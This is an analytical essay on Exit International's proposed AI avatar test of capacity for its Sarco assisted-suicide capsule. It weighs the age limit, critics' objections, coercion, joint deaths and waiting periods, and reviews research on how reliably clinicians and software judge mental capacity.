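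The reply depends on a rule that Exit International does not appear to have published. It also suits a questionnaire better than a conversation with an avatar, because a published scoring system would show applicants exactly how their answers counted, while published criteria for an avatar would not show how it had weighed a particular answer. The reply applies to human assessors too, since they could follow published criteria and report how often they pass and refuse people.

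### The age limit

Exit International already has a published, uniform rule that people must be at least 50 to receive the capsule's design. This is hard to reconcile with the first premise, that every adult of sound mind has the right to die, because a 49-year-old who passed the capacity test would have that right but could not get the design.

Nitschke told proto.life that the age rule was a way to avoid premature deaths, but he also said that a mentally competent adult's informed, rational decision to die "can never be premature". If that is true, the rule has no premature deaths to prevent. Swanton's submission raised the possibility of access for everyone over 70, so the right age is unclear even within the organisation. The limit does not affect most members, since their average age is 75, according to Prospect.

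The age limit is better defended as a precaution against mistakes in capacity tests. A young person who wrongly passes a test would usually lose more years of life than an old one, and more time in which to recover from whatever impaired their judgement. But if the limit is needed for that reason, a capacity test is not enough protection by itself, which contradicts the second premise. Nitschke has also called the choice of 50 "quite random", so a rule can be arbitrary even when it is published and applied to everyone.

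The age limit is also hard to enforce. Exit International asks for photographic proof of age before it supplies its publications, but Nitschke acknowledged to Prospect that they soon reach people outside its membership, including teenagers. A freely downloadable capsule design would be at least as hard to keep from people under 50.

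## The case for keeping a human assessor

Critics of Nitschke's plans include a policy analyst, a health-law researcher, two providers of assisted suicide and a campaign group that opposes assisted suicide. Some doubt that software could judge capacity correctly. Others would object even if it never made a mistake, because they think an assessor's job involves more than judging capacity.

### The critics and what they object to

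Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, who said that technology is never neutral, also told Euronews in 2021 that the way such systems reach their decisions would be a "black box" and that they might "cement existing inequalities and biases". She feared that relying on them would leave people with less autonomy, although Nitschke's purpose is to give them more.

Accurate software would answer the complaint about bias only if it were accurate for every group. Suppose a program assesses 1,000 people, 100 of whom speak the language of the test poorly, and gets 960 right. If half of the 40 errors fall on those 100 people, their error rate is 20 per cent, while everyone else's is about 2 per cent. Even with equal error rates, the black box would remain a problem. A person whom the software refuses will want to know why, and a refusal without reasons gives them nothing to dispute. A psychiatrist can't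 fully explain a judgement either, but an applicant can at least question the psychiatrist.

Hannah van Kolfschooten raises the accountability objection in *The ‘Sarco Suicide Pod’ and Beyond* (2024). In ordinary euthanasia a doctor is accountable. If an AI system in the capsule failed, she writes, responsibility might rest somewhere between the manufacturer, healthcare providers and even the patient. She also asks whether AI can make complex ethical judgements at all, though she is discussing software that would help doctors evaluate requests. Her warning about reducing human experience to data points concerns reviews carried out after a death, not capacity tests. An accurate program would help settle whether AI can do the job. It would fail less often, but it would still be unclear who was responsible when it did.

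Nitschke admitted to Farrant that he did not think he had found a single psychiatrist who liked the idea of AI assessment. He did not say how many he had asked or what their reasons were, so his remark does not show what psychiatrists in general think. Some may have expected the software to make mistakes, and others may have been defending their own role. In 2021 he said that Swiss psychiatrists had agreed to assess the capsule's early users, so at least a few apparently objected to the software rather than the capsule.

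Dignitas, an established Swiss assisted-suicide organisation, told Euronews that it doubted a do-it-yourself capsule would be accepted in a country where non-profits and doctors had worked together for 35 years. It did not address the AI test, so its objection does not depend on the test's accuracy. The capsule might also compete with Dignitas's own service.

Theo Boer defends gatekeepers in Meaker's WIRED article because he fears the market, so his argument does not depend on accuracy either. He might object less to a program run by a public body than to one run by Exit International.

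In *Dr Death proposes double suicide pod for couples with an AI psychiatrist*, published by the British campaign group SPUC, its communications manager, Peter Kearney, warns that distress, depression, loneliness and fear can pass for rational consent. This is partly a prediction about errors, and a good enough program would prove it wrong. But SPUC opposes all assisted suicide, even with a psychiatrist's approval, so people who want to keep both human assessors and assisted suicide cannot easily rely on its support.

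Erika Preisig's criticism should trouble Nitschke most because she shares his belief in a right to die. Preisig is a Swiss palliative care doctor whose assisted-suicide association has helped more than 600 people to die, according to Healthy Debate's *Death ‘is not a medical process. It shouldn’t be made one’* (2025). She wants doctors to remain gatekeepers because she believes that trust between doctor and patient prevents suicides when patients are in crisis, though she offers no figures for this. "It's not about power," she says. "It's about safety." Her argument rests on what a conversation between two people can do besides assess capacity, and the best case for a human assessor starts there. It does not require doctors to be better than software at judging capacity.

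### Pressure from other people

Freedom from pressure, which medical ethicists call voluntariness, is the most obvious thing a capacity test can miss. *Freiwilligkeit bei Anfragen nach Suizidassistenz* (Braun, Henking and colleagues, 2026), a German article on the voluntariness of requests for assisted suicide, describes four kinds of influence an assessor should look for. Carers might threaten to withdraw care. An official might offer information about assisted dying to someone who came to ask for a wheelchair ramp, as critics say has happened in Canada. Relatives might indicate that they would be disappointed or overwhelmed if the person chose to go on living. Or someone might argue for assisted suicide, for instance by pointing out what the person's care costs the family.

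Braun and colleagues imagine a subtler, more difficult case, in which a niece mentions during a conversation about assisted suicide that she can't go on paying for her aunt's care. This may not strictly be a threat, because the aunt may have no moral right to the money, and the niece may not intend to pressure her. The remark could still lead the aunt to choose assisted suicide.

They advise assessors to ask in detail what part other people have played and to talk to the person at least once without relatives present. Assessors should also ask about money and care, and look for ways to relieve any pressure they find. Dutch and Belgian doctors already have to rule out pressure explicitly, according to *Euthanasia in Dementia* (2022), a review of law and practice in the two countries. Owen and his co-authors wanted English law to go further by requiring assessors to consult people who know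 the applicant's circumstances.

Nitschke has not mentioned such checks in describing the avatar test, but software could ask the questions that Braun and colleagues recommend, and some people might confide more readily in a machine than in a doctor. However, a program on a home computer can't make sure that the applicant is alone. Exit International could solve that by having people take the test in a supervised room, but this would again require a human being, at least to keep others out. A test that consists only of a conversation with the applicant also leaves no way to consult people who know them.

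Human assessors do not have a strong record of detecting coercion. *Physician-assisted suicide* (2006), a literature review for British doctors, warned that coercion can be hard to detect and that doctors sometimes ignore it when they do detect it. In one Oregon case, a psychiatrist believed that a patient was under pressure from her family, but a psychologist then approved her request. Twenty years later, Braun and colleagues still say outside influence is often difficult to recognise with confidence. They add that hardly anyone has studied it in assisted suicide, so most of their examples are hypothetical. A short meeting with a stranger probably catches only the obvious cases. A human assessor can follow up a suspicion in ways that aren't possible in a single online conversation, but nobody has shown how often assessors do so successfully.

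An assessor can also be too strict about pressure. *Critique of autonomy‐based arguments against legalising assisted dying* (2022) quotes Iona Heath, a British doctor, who thinks it impossible to ensure that an apparently voluntary request "is not in some small way coerced". If any small influence were enough to invalidate a request, neither a psychiatrist nor a program could approve anyone. Braun and colleagues give a more usable account, in which other people influence every decision and the assessor has to judge whether the influence went too far. That is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide where the limit lies. English courts face a similar problem with undue influence, and *Conceptualising ‘Undue Influence’ in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities* (2021) suggests, based on their past reasoning, that they may change how strictly they apply the test when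 a decision will end a life.

### Treatable distress and other options

A depressed widower who has stopped cooking, sleeps badly and has not spoken to anyone for a fortnight may still have all four abilities that a capacity test measures. If he does, the correct result is a pass. A doctor who met him might agree that he has capacity, but also tell him that he has an illness that often responds to treatment and ask whether he would like to try it.

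The published accounts of the avatar test describe nothing of the kind. A person passes or fails. Software could include standard questions about depression and give the widower a helpline number or book him an appointment, but whether anyone then looked after him would depend on those services. A psychiatrist who sees him once, for half an hour, only to assess his capacity is not much better placed to look after him. Preisig's point about trust fits a family doctor who has known him for years, but someone else usually signs the certificate.

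A capacity test can establish that a woman knows about palliative care, but a human assessor can also get a palliative nurse to visit her, which changes the choice she faces. Braun and colleagues want assessors to build a full picture of the person's social situation, to rule out that the wish to die comes from a lack of help. They cite press reports from Canada of people with chronic illnesses or disabilities who asked for an assisted death mainly because of poverty or bad housing. Such people might well have capacity, in which case an accurate test would pass them.

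Doctors can't provide housing, and a referral doesn't help if the waiting list is two years long. Software could send the same referral. The human advantage here is mostly persistence, since a good assessor can call the housing office again when nothing happens. But whether assessors do this depends on how much time they have and how they see their job. Some ethicists whom Braun and colleagues cite also think that requests made out of poverty, though tragic, are autonomous and deserve respect.

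### Stopping the process

The clearest example of people stopping the process came in July 2024, when the organisers cancelled the Sarco's planned first use because, by their own account, they had noticed a change in the woman's mental health.

The published accounts of the avatar test describe no role for anyone who becomes worried during the 24 hours after a person passes. The person can always decide not to press the button, but that doesn't protect someone who has become confused since the test and still wants to go ahead.

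Exit International could let other people cancel a passing result, but it would have to specify who. If relatives had a veto, disapproving families could block people who are able to decide. It might be better for any serious concern to trigger a new test, so that nobody could stop the process by objection alone.

The psychiatrist who assessed the person has usually left by the time they use the capsule, but a companion who stays could still notice a change. The argument for having somebody present is therefore separate from the argument for having a psychiatrist judge capacity, though critics of the software tend to treat them as one.

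### A couple who ask to die together

Couples have already shown interest in the two-person capsule, according to NDTV. Joint deaths also happen under medical systems such as the Netherlands', where the authorities registered 54 cases of two patients dying together in 2024, including for the first time relatives who were not couples (DutchNews.nl, 2025). But Dutch law requires unbearable suffering or an incurable condition, so a healthy spouse would not normally qualify, whereas Nitschke's rules require only that the spouse be an adult with capacity.

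Ruth and Martin are an invented couple, both 78. Martin has advanced heart failure. Ruth is healthy, but Martin has always handled the money and the driving and kept in touch with most of their friends, and she has hardly spent a night alone in fifty years. They ask to die together. Both have capacity, and both pass a capacity test. Ruth knows what help she could get as a widow and accepts that it would be available to her. She consistently explains her decision by saying that she does not want to live without Martin.

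Ruth could have come to that reason in very different ways. She may have felt this way for twenty years and told her friends so long before Martin fell ill. Martin may have said, without meaning to pressure her, that he can't die in peace if he has to picture her alone. Or perhaps she asked their son whether she could live with him, and he said no.

Ruth's abilities are the same in every version, so the test result is the same too. *Assisted death in eating disorders* (2024), a systematic review, lists four conditions for a voluntary request. The person must act with deliberate intention, from authentic desires, with sufficient understanding, and free from controlling or coercive influences. A capacity test deals mostly with understanding. An assessor needs to know about Martin and the son to find out whether Ruth is free from controlling influence.

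Martin could also be the one under pressure. He might want to live out the months he has left, but he knows that Ruth wants to die with him and that he may soon be too ill to take part. He may then choose an earlier date for her sake, and because he is the one who is ill, nobody would think to ask whether she was influencing him.

None of this proves that either of them is acting under pressure. Couples make most of their important decisions together, and depending on someone is not the same as being coerced by them. But there is still reason to ask about pressure. *Factors associated with multiple‐death suicides among rural US decedents* (2025) identifies mutual dependency, most often between partners, as a common theme. A case report, *Attempted Suicides in the Elderly With Existing DNRs* (2021), cites an analysis from England and Wales suggesting that better care for physical and mental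 illness would probably prevent some joint suicides. Boer has also expressed concern to the BBC, in remarks relayed by the anti-abortion group Live Action, about a general tendency to "hero-ify" dying together. If other people admire joint deaths as proof of devotion, a spouse with doubts may feel that backing out would be a betrayal.

Requiring both partners to press their buttons at the same time does not solve this, and may make it worse. If the decisions were separate, Martin could still go ahead after Ruth said no, but with linked buttons her refusal stops his death as well as her own. She would have to disappoint him while he lay beside her, after weeks of planning and perhaps a journey to another country.

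A careful assessor would talk to each of them alone, well before that point. The assessor could ask Martin how he would feel if Ruth decided to live, and ask Ruth whether she would still want to die if he died naturally in the spring. Just as important, the assessor could turn the couple down without telling Martin who had hesitated, which would give Ruth a private way out. Software could do this too, if it questioned them separately and reported only a joint result. That feature would be worthwhile, and it would need far simpler technology than judging capacity does. An assessor could also suggest that Ruth try a few weeks of help at home before deciding, and then ask how it went.

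### The 24-hour window

Enforcing a waiting period is the easiest of these jobs for software, because it only requires counting days. However, the avatar test, as Nitschke has described it, sets a deadline but no waiting period.

Healthy Debate reports that in ordinary Swiss practice, doctors hold two consultations at least 14 days apart, and that foreigners, once approved, can wait as long as they like before travelling. With the avatar test, a person could gain access to the capsule after one conversation and lose it the next day.

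The short window stops people from relying on an old assessment, and on this one point Exit International's rule is stricter than the practice the group wants to replace. For a person who has thought about dying for years, repeating a conversation may be only a nuisance.

The argument on the other side draws on Nitschke's own belief, which he shared with Prospect without offering data, that old people who know they have a way to die feel calmer about death and live longer as a result. If he is right, a permission that expires after a day gives much less comfort than one that lasts. He could reply that the comfort comes from being able to retake the test, but this would only reassure people who are confident of passing again.

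People with dementia already face this difficulty. *Dementia and assisted suicide and euthanasia* (2016) points out that they may die earlier than they would have preferred, because others may judge them incompetent if they wait. The 24-hour window could create the same worry in people whose capacity is stable. If the software wrongly refuses 10 per cent of people who have capacity, and its errors are independent between attempts, someone with capacity who lets a pass lapse has a one in ten chance of failing the next test. A higher error rate gives a hesitant person more reason to use the pass before it expires. The strain is greater for a couple, because if Ruth lets her pass expire, Martin can't use his in the two-person capsule either.

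Two conversations would deal with most of this. The first would start a waiting period of, say, two weeks, and the second would take place shortly before the act, so that the assessment was still current. The second would also provide some evidence that the wish had lasted. Braun and colleagues explain that Germany's constitutional court looks for a decision with a certain permanence and inner firmness, which is hard to establish in one conversation, whether with an AI or a psychiatrist. If Nitschke's description of the traditional method as five minutes with a psychiatrist is even roughly fair, human assessors have also been neglecting to check whether the wish lasts.

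### Is all of this just paternalism?

Speaking to Farrant, Nitschke rejected the idea of doctors "running around giving you permission or not to die". A defender of his proposal could make the same objection to every function described above, since an applicant who has capacity would still be asked to discuss her marriage with a stranger, see a nurse and come back in a fortnight. *Critical Medical Ethics as an Approach to the Debate About Assisted Suicide* (2025), by German ethicists, calls the view that her own will is enough an autonomy-only approach, because it does not also require unbearable suffering. Supporters of this view say that it avoids an indirect form of paternalism.

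The charge of paternalism is weakest against checks for pressure. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, and if Martin has worn Ruth down, it is doubtful that the choice is hers. Nitschke accepted this in 2022, when he made freedom from undue influence a condition. Stopping someone who has lost capacity is also consistent with his principles, since he holds that only people of sound mind have the right to die.

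Offering treatment or care is not paternalistic as long as the person can refuse it and still go ahead. It becomes paternalistic when a refusal counts against them. That line is easy to cross, since an assessor who recommends antidepressants for the third time may believe he is only making an offer. Braun and colleagues note that people can also be pressured not to choose death, such as when a doctor threatens to stop treating a patient if she keeps asking to die. A human assessor can therefore apply pressure as well as guard against it. A program can't take offence at a refusal, though its designers could still steer people through the wording of the questions.

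The defenders' case is strongest on waiting periods. Two weeks is a long time for someone who is suffering greatly and has made up their mind, and the delay does nothing for that person. The justification has to be that an assessor can't tell such people from those who would change their minds, and that a wait helps to distinguish them. That may justify a short wait, but it is a poor reason for one of several months.

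The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Criminalisation of assisted suicide services unconstitutional* (2020) recognises a right to a self-determined death, including the freedom to use help that others give willingly. According to the judgment's headnotes, the state may ban forms of assistance that endanger autonomy, but it must leave people able to get voluntary help in practice. The court also held that nobody can be obliged to assist. Together these principles create a problem for anyone who wants doctors to carry out every check. Healthy Debate reports that only about 40 doctors in Switzerland, a country of nine million people, regard assisting a suicide as a medical duty. If each applicant needs several long conversations with one of them, sensible safeguards could amount to a ban for most people.

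Much of the work does not need a doctor, however. Ruth may most need a social worker who sees her alone, asks about her son and finds someone to help her at home. She could have all of that without giving up her right to ask again.

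## How reliably people judge the capacity to choose death

Nitschke jokes about three psychiatrists who gave four answers. Researchers have measured how often clinicians agree about mental capacity, and their results give some support to the complaint behind his joke. Clinicians who rely on unaided judgement often disagree about borderline patients, but they agree much more when they use a structured interview. Nearly all the measurements come from decisions about treatment or research rather than decisions to die.

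### Instruments made for other decisions

Clinicians have been trying to standardise capacity assessment for decades, mostly with structured interviews and questionnaires. Kupsch and colleagues examined whether any of these would suit a request for assisted suicide. They started from an earlier review of 17 instruments published up to 2018, then searched five databases for newer ones in October 2022 and March 2024. Two researchers independently screened 4,684 titles and abstracts and found six more. All 23 instruments assess the capacity to consent to treatment.

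Only six instruments covered all four abilities and could be used for the decision a person was facing. The reviewers could not obtain one of them, so they analysed five. They checked whether each instrument assumed an illness and a choice of treatments, whether it suited only one group of patients, whether it covered anything beyond the four abilities, and whether it addressed the assessor's influence on the result. They concluded that none of the five would work for assisted suicide without limits or changes.

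The main obstacle is that capacity interviews assume an illness and a treatment. Typically, the interviewer tells patients about their diagnosis and the proposed treatment, asks them to explain this information in their own words, and then asks whether they think it applies to them. Ruth, the healthy wife in the earlier example, could not answer most of these questions. The Competency Interview Schedule is even narrower because its designers wrote it for psychiatric patients who might have electroconvulsive therapy. It includes a question about whether the patient believes the staff expect them to stay in hospital. The Bedside Capacity Assessment Tool suits a wide range of clinical situations, but its designers advise against using it in complex cases, which surely include requests to die.

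The U-Doc, a Swiss form whose name is short for the German for "capacity document", comes closest. It is also designed for decisions about treatment, but assessors can adapt some of its items for a person who is not ill. It covers values, life history and emotions as well as the four abilities, and has questions about pressure from other people and from within. In Ruth's case, those questions might lead the assessor to Martin and the son. The form also includes a reminder for assessors to examine their own values and conflicts of interest, which the other four instruments lack. The reminder is a weak protection against bias, since people with strong preconceptions may not recognise them.

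Two careful assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same person if they used different published instruments, because the instruments define the abilities differently. Some measure appreciation by whether patients acknowledge their illness and treatment options, and others by whether patients can anticipate the consequences of their decision. The man who believes he deserves his pain would probably fail the first kind of test because he denies that any treatment could help him, but he might pass the second because he can accurately describe what would follow from his death.

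Kupsch and colleagues did not appraise the quality of the studies their review added, and they may have left out useful tools based on other models, such as the Mental Capacity Act, by requiring all four abilities. They also found that developers had often checked their instruments against expert opinion or the Mini-Mental State Examination. Critics consider that examination unsuitable for assessing capacity, but Nitschke included it in his 2022 plan. A German research group is now developing an instrument specifically for requests for assisted suicide.

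### How often clinicians agree

The percentage of cases in which two assessors agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some by chance. Researchers often use a corrected score called kappa:

κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

Suppose two psychiatrists assess the same 100 people, and each passes 80. They pass the same 70 people and refuse the same 10, so they agree on 80 per cent of cases. If each had passed 80 people at random, they would still have been expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This low score reflects a real problem, because the second psychiatrist would pass half of the 20 people the first refuses.

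Marson et al. (1997) reported an early and much-cited experiment in *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimers-Disease*. Five doctors experienced in assessing people with dementia watched videotaped interviews with 45 older people. Of these, 29 had mild Alzheimer's disease, but the doctors did not know which people had the diagnosis. *Legal and Ethics Considerations in Capacity Evaluation for Medical Aid in Dying* cites the experiment as evidence that assessors vary considerably. *Performing capacity evaluations*, a review for clinicians, also describes the reliability of doctors' unstructured judgements as poor.

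A larger study compared five experienced psychiatrists' judgments of 555 videotaped interviews with 188 people who had Alzheimer's disease. The psychiatrists judged whether each person could appoint someone to make research decisions for them, consent to a hypothetical drug trial, or consent to a hypothetical neurosurgery trial. Agreement between pairs of psychiatrists, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.17 (conventionally called slight) to 0.64 (substantial). For the whole group, kappa was between 0.40 and 0.45. Because the psychiatrists judged the same recordings, differences in interviewing or in a patient's condition on the day cannot explain their disagreement.

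The capacity of people with Alzheimer's disease is hard to judge, and raters can agree much better about other groups. In a study of 40 patients, the average kappa between raters was 0.76. The patients the raters disagreed about had scores on capacity tests between those of patients whom every rater judged capable and those of patients whom every rater judged incapable. This is consistent with clinicians disagreeing mostly about borderline cases. Nobody knows how many people who apply to use the Sarco would be borderline, so neither this study's figure nor the one for Alzheimer's patients can be assumed to apply to them.

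Structured interviews seem to make judgements of capacity much more reliable. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, three psychiatrists used one of the best-known instruments to score 39 psychiatric inpatients on the four abilities. Their agreement was between 0.96 and 1, where 1 is perfect. In *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, a study of patients in a secure hospital, psychiatrists trained in the same instrument reached a kappa above 0.946. Agreement was easier there because they interviewed patients jointly and heard the same answers. The psychiatrist Matthew Hotopf, who co-wrote *Concepts of mental capacity for patients requesting assisted suicide* (Price, McCormack and colleagues, 2014), had also reviewed the evidence on reliability and found it good when assessors follow rigorous procedures but weaker when they do not.

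*Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) studied 195 people admitted to a medical ward in Lausanne. Thirty-eight were unconscious or so severely impaired that they plainly could not consent. A senior psychiatrist judged that another 14 lacked capacity. The percentages in the study imply that experienced clinicians identified eight of those 14 and a fixed questionnaire identified only five. If the psychiatrist was right, the questionnaire wrongly passed the other nine. But the study used one psychiatrist's opinion as the reference standard, and Nitschke disputes the reliability of such opinions.

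His complaint is therefore fair when applied to an unaided psychiatrist, but software could easily outperform one. It would be harder to outperform a person using a good structured interview, which doesn't require AI.

### Judging a request to die

There is much less evidence about requests to die. For *Attitudes of Oregon psychiatrists toward physician-assisted suicide* (1996), Ganzini and colleagues sent a questionnaire to all 418 psychiatrists in Oregon, and 321 replied. Only 6 per cent were very confident that they could tell in a single evaluation whether a psychiatric disorder was impairing a patient's judgement, while 43 per cent were somewhat confident and 51 per cent were not at all confident.

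Psychiatrists who doubt their judgment may still be accurate, and these psychiatrists were asked about a single consultation. Many might have felt more confident after a second meeting or a talk with the patient's family doctor. The avatar test, as Nitschke describes it, also relies on one conversation with a stranger.

Published reviews differ on how much assessors disagree about requests to die. According to *Assisted death in eating disorders*, doctors frequently disagree about the capacity of psychiatric patients who ask for an assisted death, and there is modest evidence that they tend to overestimate it. *Legal and Ethics Considerations* suggests that variation between assessors may be less of a problem in assisted dying than elsewhere, but it relies on a qualitative study of Canadian clinicians' experiences, which could not measure whether two clinicians would reach the same verdict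 on the same person. The reviews may also differ because they cover different patients, since psychiatric cases are probably harder to judge than most of those the Canadian clinicians see.

Capacity verdicts are often hard to check from written records. *Capacity and assisted dying/assisted suicide* (2023), the Complex Life & Death Decisions (CLADD) Research Group's evidence to a British parliamentary committee, cites a 2016 analysis by Doernberg, Peteet and Kim of Dutch psychiatric patients who had asked for an assisted death. In over half of the cases, the capacity evaluation only stated that the patient had capacity, without referring to specific criteria. The doctors may have considered each ability carefully without writing it down, but nobody reading the record could tell. Either software or a psychiatrist with a recorder could easily keep a full transcript.

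Assessors also get little chance to learn from wrongly passing someone. *Legal and Ethics Considerations* quotes two law professors who point out that the validity of a capacity assessment can rarely be tested afterwards, because a patient who passes will presumably be dead. A person who is wrongly refused can complain, so an assessor who adjusted to complaints, or a developer who adjusted a program to them, might become too lenient without noticing.

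### Two reasons for disagreement

Assessors can disagree because at least one of them has misjudged the person, or because they differ over how much ability is enough. Suppose two psychiatrists rate a man's decision-making ability out of ten, and both require a six. One mistakes his deafness for confusion and gives him a five, while the other gives him a seven. A hearing aid and a second interview would probably resolve the disagreement. Now suppose they both give him a seven, but one requires a six and the other an eight. More interviews would not help, because they already agree about his ability.

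The choice of threshold can make a large difference to how many people fail a competence test. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, researchers gave 37 people with Alzheimer's a standard test and applied two sets of pass marks to the same answers. 31 people failed on at least one ability when the pass marks were based on normal scores, compared with 23 when they were based on expert judgement.

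*Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy* shows the same effect in people with blood cancer. The researchers graded 114 patients on five levels and counted the 28 below the top level as lacking some competence. Half of the 28 were only one level below the top, so lowering the threshold by one level would have halved the estimated rate of incapacity.

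It is hard to say how much clinicians disagree because they observe different things and how much because they apply different standards. Psychiatrists agreed almost perfectly when they scored abilities with a structured instrument, but only moderately when they gave verdicts on the videotaped interviews. This suggests that many of them observe the same abilities but apply different standards for capacity. The evidence is weak, however, because the studies involved different patients and methods. The two causes can also be difficult to separate. An assessor deciding whether a man's hopelessness about treatment is a symptom or a realistic view is both observing him and applying a standard.

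A threshold also combines two choices that *Legal and Ethics Considerations* separates: how much understanding a person needs, and how certain the assessor must be that the person has it. The earlier calculation, which weighed the harm of a wrongful pass against that of a wrongful refusal, dealt only with certainty. An assessor could require near certainty that someone has a fairly modest level of understanding, which the article says may be desirable.

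People who demand a high level of understanding usually do so because death is irreversible. The article leans towards a lower level, because the choice between dying and not dying is simpler than most medical decisions and does not require detailed knowledge of one's illness. It adds that the stakes are arguably lower for a terminally ill person than for someone who could live for years. This reasoning is more persuasive for the patients covered by American laws than for the people Nitschke wants to include, because a healthy person gives up much more life and has to understand what that life might be like.

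### Where the standards come from

An assessor's standard for capacity may depend on their view of assisted suicide. *Evaluation of Competence to Consent to Assisted Suicide* (Ganzini, Leong and colleagues, 2000) reports a survey of American forensic psychiatrists, who specialise in legal questions such as competence. Of the 456 sent questionnaires, 290 replied. Among those willing to accept a role for psychiatrists in these assessments, 78 per cent wanted a very stringent standard, even if it excluded some competent people. Those who thought assisted suicide was never acceptable wanted a higher threshold and more extensive review than the others.

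In the same survey, 58 per cent of psychiatrists thought that major depression should automatically mean a finding of incapacity. A psychiatrist who rejected that rule could agree with the diagnosis and still find that the patient had capacity. Ganzini and her co-authors concluded that standards and thresholds for this decision "cannot be scientifically determined", and that they develop through debate, consensus and court rulings.

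These answers came from a 1997 questionnaire about terminally ill patients, not from assessments of real people. They support Nitschke's suspicion that values influence assessments, but not his view that the profession is hostile to assisted suicide. Two-thirds of the forensic psychiatrists thought assisted suicide was ethical in at least some circumstances. Schwartz, Curry and colleagues surveyed 397 doctors in Connecticut and found that psychiatrists were more likely to support it than internists or family doctors. However, only 5 per cent of the forensic psychiatrists would have gone as far as Nitschke and legalised it for any competent patient.

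Of the forensic psychiatrists who thought assisted suicide was never acceptable, 61 per cent considered it unethical for a psychiatrist to assess competence for it. In Oregon, psychiatrists' views on legalisation also influenced whether they would agree to evaluate patients. Assessors will therefore tend to be people who accept the practice. This may bias assessments towards finding people competent, which is the opposite of the bias Nitschke complains about.

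The Commission on Assisted Dying had trouble even agreeing on what capacity meant. This private British inquiry, funded by two supporters of assisted dying, recommended in 2012 that terminally ill adults should be able to choose an assisted death, with capacity as a central safeguard. Price and colleagues analysed 36 transcripts of oral evidence and 12 written submissions to it. Every witness who discussed capacity considered it important, but few defined it, and the panel asked none of them to. Of the ten submissions that contained an explicit account of capacity, five treated it as a mainly intellectual ability, and five took a broader view that included things like emotion and motive. Three of the five narrow accounts came from strong supporters of legalisation, while none of the people who gave broader ones stated a position, but these numbers are too small to prove a pattern.

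The witnesses also disagreed about people who want to die so as not to be a burden. One called an altruistic choice "perfectly reasonable". Another thought an assessor should look for selfish reasons, meaning that the person was choosing death for their own sake and not for somebody else's. A program questioning the aunt whose niece can no longer pay for her care would need to follow one view or the other.

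Two of the researchers, Price and Hotopf, had warned the Commission about relying on capacity as a safeguard, but they left their own evidence out of the analysis. Few of the witnesses were experts in mental health, so the results show the range of views in the debate better than they show what specialists think.

The Complex Life & Death Decisions Research Group told MPs that someone who sees a request to die as unusual and risky will want a rigorous assessment, while someone who sees it as a reasonable response to suffering will accept a much lighter one. The group warned that these assumptions may go unstated, both in the design of a system and in individual cases. This warning applies equally to Exit International and to psychiatrists.

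### What software could standardise

A program could ask everyone the same core questions and score the answers by the same rules, without getting tired or impatient. That could reduce errors caused by rushed interviews and uneven questioning.

A consistent program can still make consistent mistakes. If it mistook a particular accent for confused speech, running the test again would probably repeat the error. When two psychiatrists disagree about someone, that is at least a warning that the case is difficult. Replacing both with one program would remove that warning unless the developers built in another, such as referring uncertain cases to a person.

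A program also cannot settle the threshold. Somebody has to decide in advance what level of certainty is required, which abilities count, and how much of each a person needs. Training the program on past verdicts would not avoid the choice, because it would reproduce the standards of whichever clinicians had supplied them. A program built by Exit International and one built by the strictest forensic psychiatrists could each be consistent and still reach different verdicts about Ruth every time.

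Consistency is also easiest to achieve when a test requires very little. Assessors would rarely disagree about whether someone had answered the capsule's three questions correctly, but those answers reveal almost nothing about whether the person can decide to die. Ramos-Pozón (2025), in *The role of the ethics expert in Spanish legislation on euthanasia*, argues that the standard test of the four abilities misses a patient's values, emotions and life story, and recommends exploring them through narrative interviews. Price and colleagues warn that a broader idea of capacity could make the process more subjective and the safeguard less reliable. Both points seem right. A designer who wants to include what matters to the person will probably have to accept more disagreement between assessors, and a program would only hide that disagreement by giving one of the possible answers.

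### More than psychiatrists or software

English law does not reserve capacity assessment for psychiatrists or other doctors, although Nitschke presents the choice as one between psychiatrists and software. The CLADD group applies the same approach to assisted dying on the grounds that the decision often raises existential questions more than medical ones. Psychiatrists may not welcome this. Of the forensic psychiatrists in the American survey, 59 per cent thought that only psychiatrists with forensic certification or from an approved panel should do the assessment, and only 11 per cent thought that any licensed doctor could do it competently.

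Researchers have begun to test whether other professionals reach the same conclusions. In *Project DECIDE II*, a dementia trial whose protocol appeared in 2025, dementia care managers will assess whether people can make an advance directive. Physicians or psychotherapists will then give a second opinion from recordings of the conversations. An advance directive is a very different decision from suicide, but good agreement between the two assessments would be a reason to try the same comparison with requests to die.

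Another option is to add people instead of replacing them. Spain requires a responsible doctor, a consulting doctor from outside that doctor's team, and approval from a commission before an assisted death. Ramos-Pozón would put ethics experts on the commissions. In the American survey, 73 per cent of the forensic psychiatrists wanted at least two independent examiners, and 44 per cent wanted a judge to review the decision.

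Ganzini and her co-authors thought that such a process could limit the effect of any one assessor's bias, but worried that dying people might be too weak to complete it. This concern is serious for someone with only weeks to live, but less so for the healthy applicants Nitschke also wants to admit, who could manage several interviews and wait for the results.

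## Whether AI could make the judgement, alone or beside a clinician

The researchers who have written most directly about AI and capacity want software to help a human assessor rather than replace one. There is little evidence yet for either use. Researchers have tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on guardianship files, psychiatric interviews and suicide risk, sometimes with good results. No published study appears to have tested whether AI can judge a person's capacity to choose death.

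### Software as an assistant

MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence*, see the most promise in using AI before an assessment. In a hospital, a team that doubts a patient's capacity can ask a psychiatrist to assess the patient. Software could read the records first and warn the psychiatrist that, in most similar cases, the assessment had not changed the patient's care. It could also sort patients by how likely they were to lack capacity, and suggest a cause. A patient who has misunderstood an operation because nobody explained it properly needs a better explanation, while a patient with dementia may need a different kind of interview.

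MacIntyre and colleagues also hope that software could expose doctors' biases. Doctors request capacity assessments disproportionately often for patients from racial minorities, and a program that flagged this pattern might prompt a psychiatrist to ask why other doctors doubted this particular patient's capacity. MacIntyre and colleagues acknowledge that a program trained on those doctors' records could learn the same bias. Their paper is an ethical argument, and they did not test any software.

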